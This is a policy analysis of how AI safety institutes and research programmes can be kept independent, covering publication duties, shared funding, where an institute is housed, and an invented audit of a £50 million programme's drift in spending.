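If officials must publish their reports and put dangerous details in a separate classified annex, they can't withhold a whole report because of a few pages. But staff have to write two versions, and a mistake could reveal something useful to an attacker. The United States has had a similar rule for university research since 1985, when President Reagan directed that the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification if it needed to control them. This let universities take defence money and still publish. After 2001, some agencies wrote publication limits into contracts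 for unclassified work, so an auditor should read the contracts as well as the policy.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the spy agencies, marks each deleted passage in its public reports with asterisks, so readers can see where something is missing. But the Prime Minister has to clear the reports, and the committee's report on Russia, sent to him in October 2019, came out only in July 2020, after a general election. A publishing duty therefore needs a deadline. It also needs a public list of the reports with annexes, because an annex that gets longer as the public version gets shorter is a sign that the duty is failing.

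H.R. 9363 sets no duty or deadline for publication. It would also exempt anything the center receives from companies from freedom of information requests, so outsiders would have little chance of finding out what the director had left unpublished.

A public list of awards is the cheapest safeguard, and it lets outsiders count a funder's grants for themselves. In evidence to Congress on nanotechnology, Maynard (2008) used published lists of American and European projects to assess how relevant each project was to the technology's risks. Titles alone are often too vague for that, so the list should include amounts, dates and a short description of each project. It needs more detail if two outsiders can't agree on what a large part of the money was for. Publication can expose researchers on sensitive subjects to harassment or foreign spies, but a funder can leave out a few names and still give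 the topics and amounts.

### Sharing the bill

If companies, charities or other governments share the cost of a programme, no single funder can easily redirect it for its own purposes or close it down. The best precedent is the Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit founded in 1980 to study air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have each paid about half of its core budget, and neither chooses its studies. When industry disputed a Harvard study linking fine particles to early death, the institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the main finding.

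The arrangement works partly because the regulator and the car makers want different answers. A fund supported only by AI developers would lack these opposing interests. Kraprayoon proposes a research consortium in which companies would supply models and computing power, keep the commercial rights, and let the government use the results for its own purposes. These terms would encourage companies to join, but they wouldn't require anyone to publish.

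Gifts in kind create a less obvious dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the Treasury has promised the lab. The companies set the price of the credits, and the lab can't use them to pay salaries or buy access to a competitor's models. The risk is moderate because the lab will look for biological threats rather than evaluate its donors. The same gift would be much more worrying if it went to an institute that tests the companies' models.

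The Institute for Progress wants Congress to create a foundation that could accept outside money for NIST, with public money still paying for the center's core work. That division is sensible, and a limit on any one donor's share, perhaps a quarter, would also help. Warning signs of donor influence include a change of topics soon after a donor arrives and a long run of reports that don't criticize the donors' products.

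### Where an institute should sit

Even a well-written purpose has to compete with the aims of the ministry around it.

| Host | What it offers | What it pulls the work toward |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Skill in measurement, trust from companies | Products, exports, influence over foreign rules |
| Science ministry | Links to universities, open research | Growth and support for domestic AI companies |
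| Energy department | Large computers, nuclear weapons expertise | Using AI for science, nuclear risks |
| Defence or intelligence agency | Secret information, larger budgets | Cyber-attacks, rivals' models, secrecy |
| Independent authority | Distance from ministers | Its own survival, since it has no minister to defend its budget |

The US testing center is housed at NIST, a standards body whose role isn't purely technical. The Department of Commerce told the testing center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to help ensure American dominance of AI standards. NIST also has an AI manufacturing center, run with the nonprofit MITRE, that aims to increase drone production tenfold in two years for civilian and military use. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the testing center to the Energy, State or War Department,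 partly because promoting growth can conflict with safety.

H.R. 9363 wouldn't settle that question. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study moving the center, and only within the Commerce Department.

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and other staff, but it also has its own work for them. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, would have directed the department to promote AI in support of its missions in national security, science and energy. A testing center there could easily end up serving the department's own projects. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations* describes a bill for a shared testbed, which would let NIST use the laboratories without moving there.

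An agency's reputation may also be out of date. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) examines the three bodies that were assigned classified AI testing in June 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA's leaders had been purged, and the Treasury knew about threats to banks but little about AI in general. The Brennan Center says Congress could create and fund an independent testing authority instead.

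For most governments, a civilian science or standards body is probably the best host for a safety institute, if the institute has a written right to borrow experts with security clearances and use classified laboratories. The institute's director should have a fixed term, and its budget should be separate from any fund that invests in AI companies. A government that can't offer those protections has a stronger reason to set up an independent authority.

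### An audit of a £50 million programme

In an invented example, a government sets aside £50 million over four years to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced AI, whether through failure, misaligned behaviour or misuse. After two years, a new minister moves the programme from the science ministry to a security agency but leaves its stated purpose unchanged.

The auditor should request:

- every version of the remit, with dates, and the advice ministers received about the move;
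- each call for proposals, including drafts, eligibility rules and scoring criteria;
- all applications, funded or not, with reviewers' scores and the reason for any decision that departed from them;
- the record of payments, with money from outside donors listed separately;
- a list of all finished reports, including the unpublished ones.

Before opening the payment records, the auditor looks up how an outside panel thought the money should be divided. The panel proposed one split at the start and another after two years, when there was more evidence on cyber-attacks. Two readers then sort the projects by topic without seeing the dates or the winners' names. If they often disagree, the auditor should report a range for each topic.

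| Topic | Years 1–2, spent | Years 1–2, panel | Years 3–4, spent | Years 3–4, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | £8m | £8m | £6m | £10.5m |
| Attack and misuse | £6m | £6m | £14m | £12m |
| Failures in ordinary use | £5m | £6m | £3m | £7.5m |
| Not safety research | £1m | £0 | £7m | £0 |
| Total | £20m | £20m | £30m | £30m |

The £7 million for projects that aren't safety research is a bigger problem than the most noticeable change, the increase for attack and misuse from £6 million to £14 million. The panel would have approved most of that increase. The auditor reads the £7 million of other projects and finds that most use AI to defend government networks. They may be good projects, but they belong in another budget. Misaligned behaviour and ordinary failures each received £4.5 million less than the panel advised.

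The auditor should also check how much money went to defence companies and how many reports came out within six months. If defence companies received more after the move and fewer reports came out in that time, the case that funding drifted toward strategic interests is stronger.

A shortage of good proposals can't explain the shortfall in funding for research on misaligned behaviour. In years 3 and 4, reviewers judged £11 million worth of proposals on that topic good enough to fund, and the agency funded £6 million. The £5 million it turned down was more than the whole shortfall, and it funded attack research that reviewers had scored lower.

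If only £6.5 million worth of proposals had passed review, a shortage of fundable proposals would explain most of the gap. The auditor would then have to compare the two calls for proposals. If the new call required every applicant to have a security clearance or a defence partner, the agency itself may have caused the shortage.
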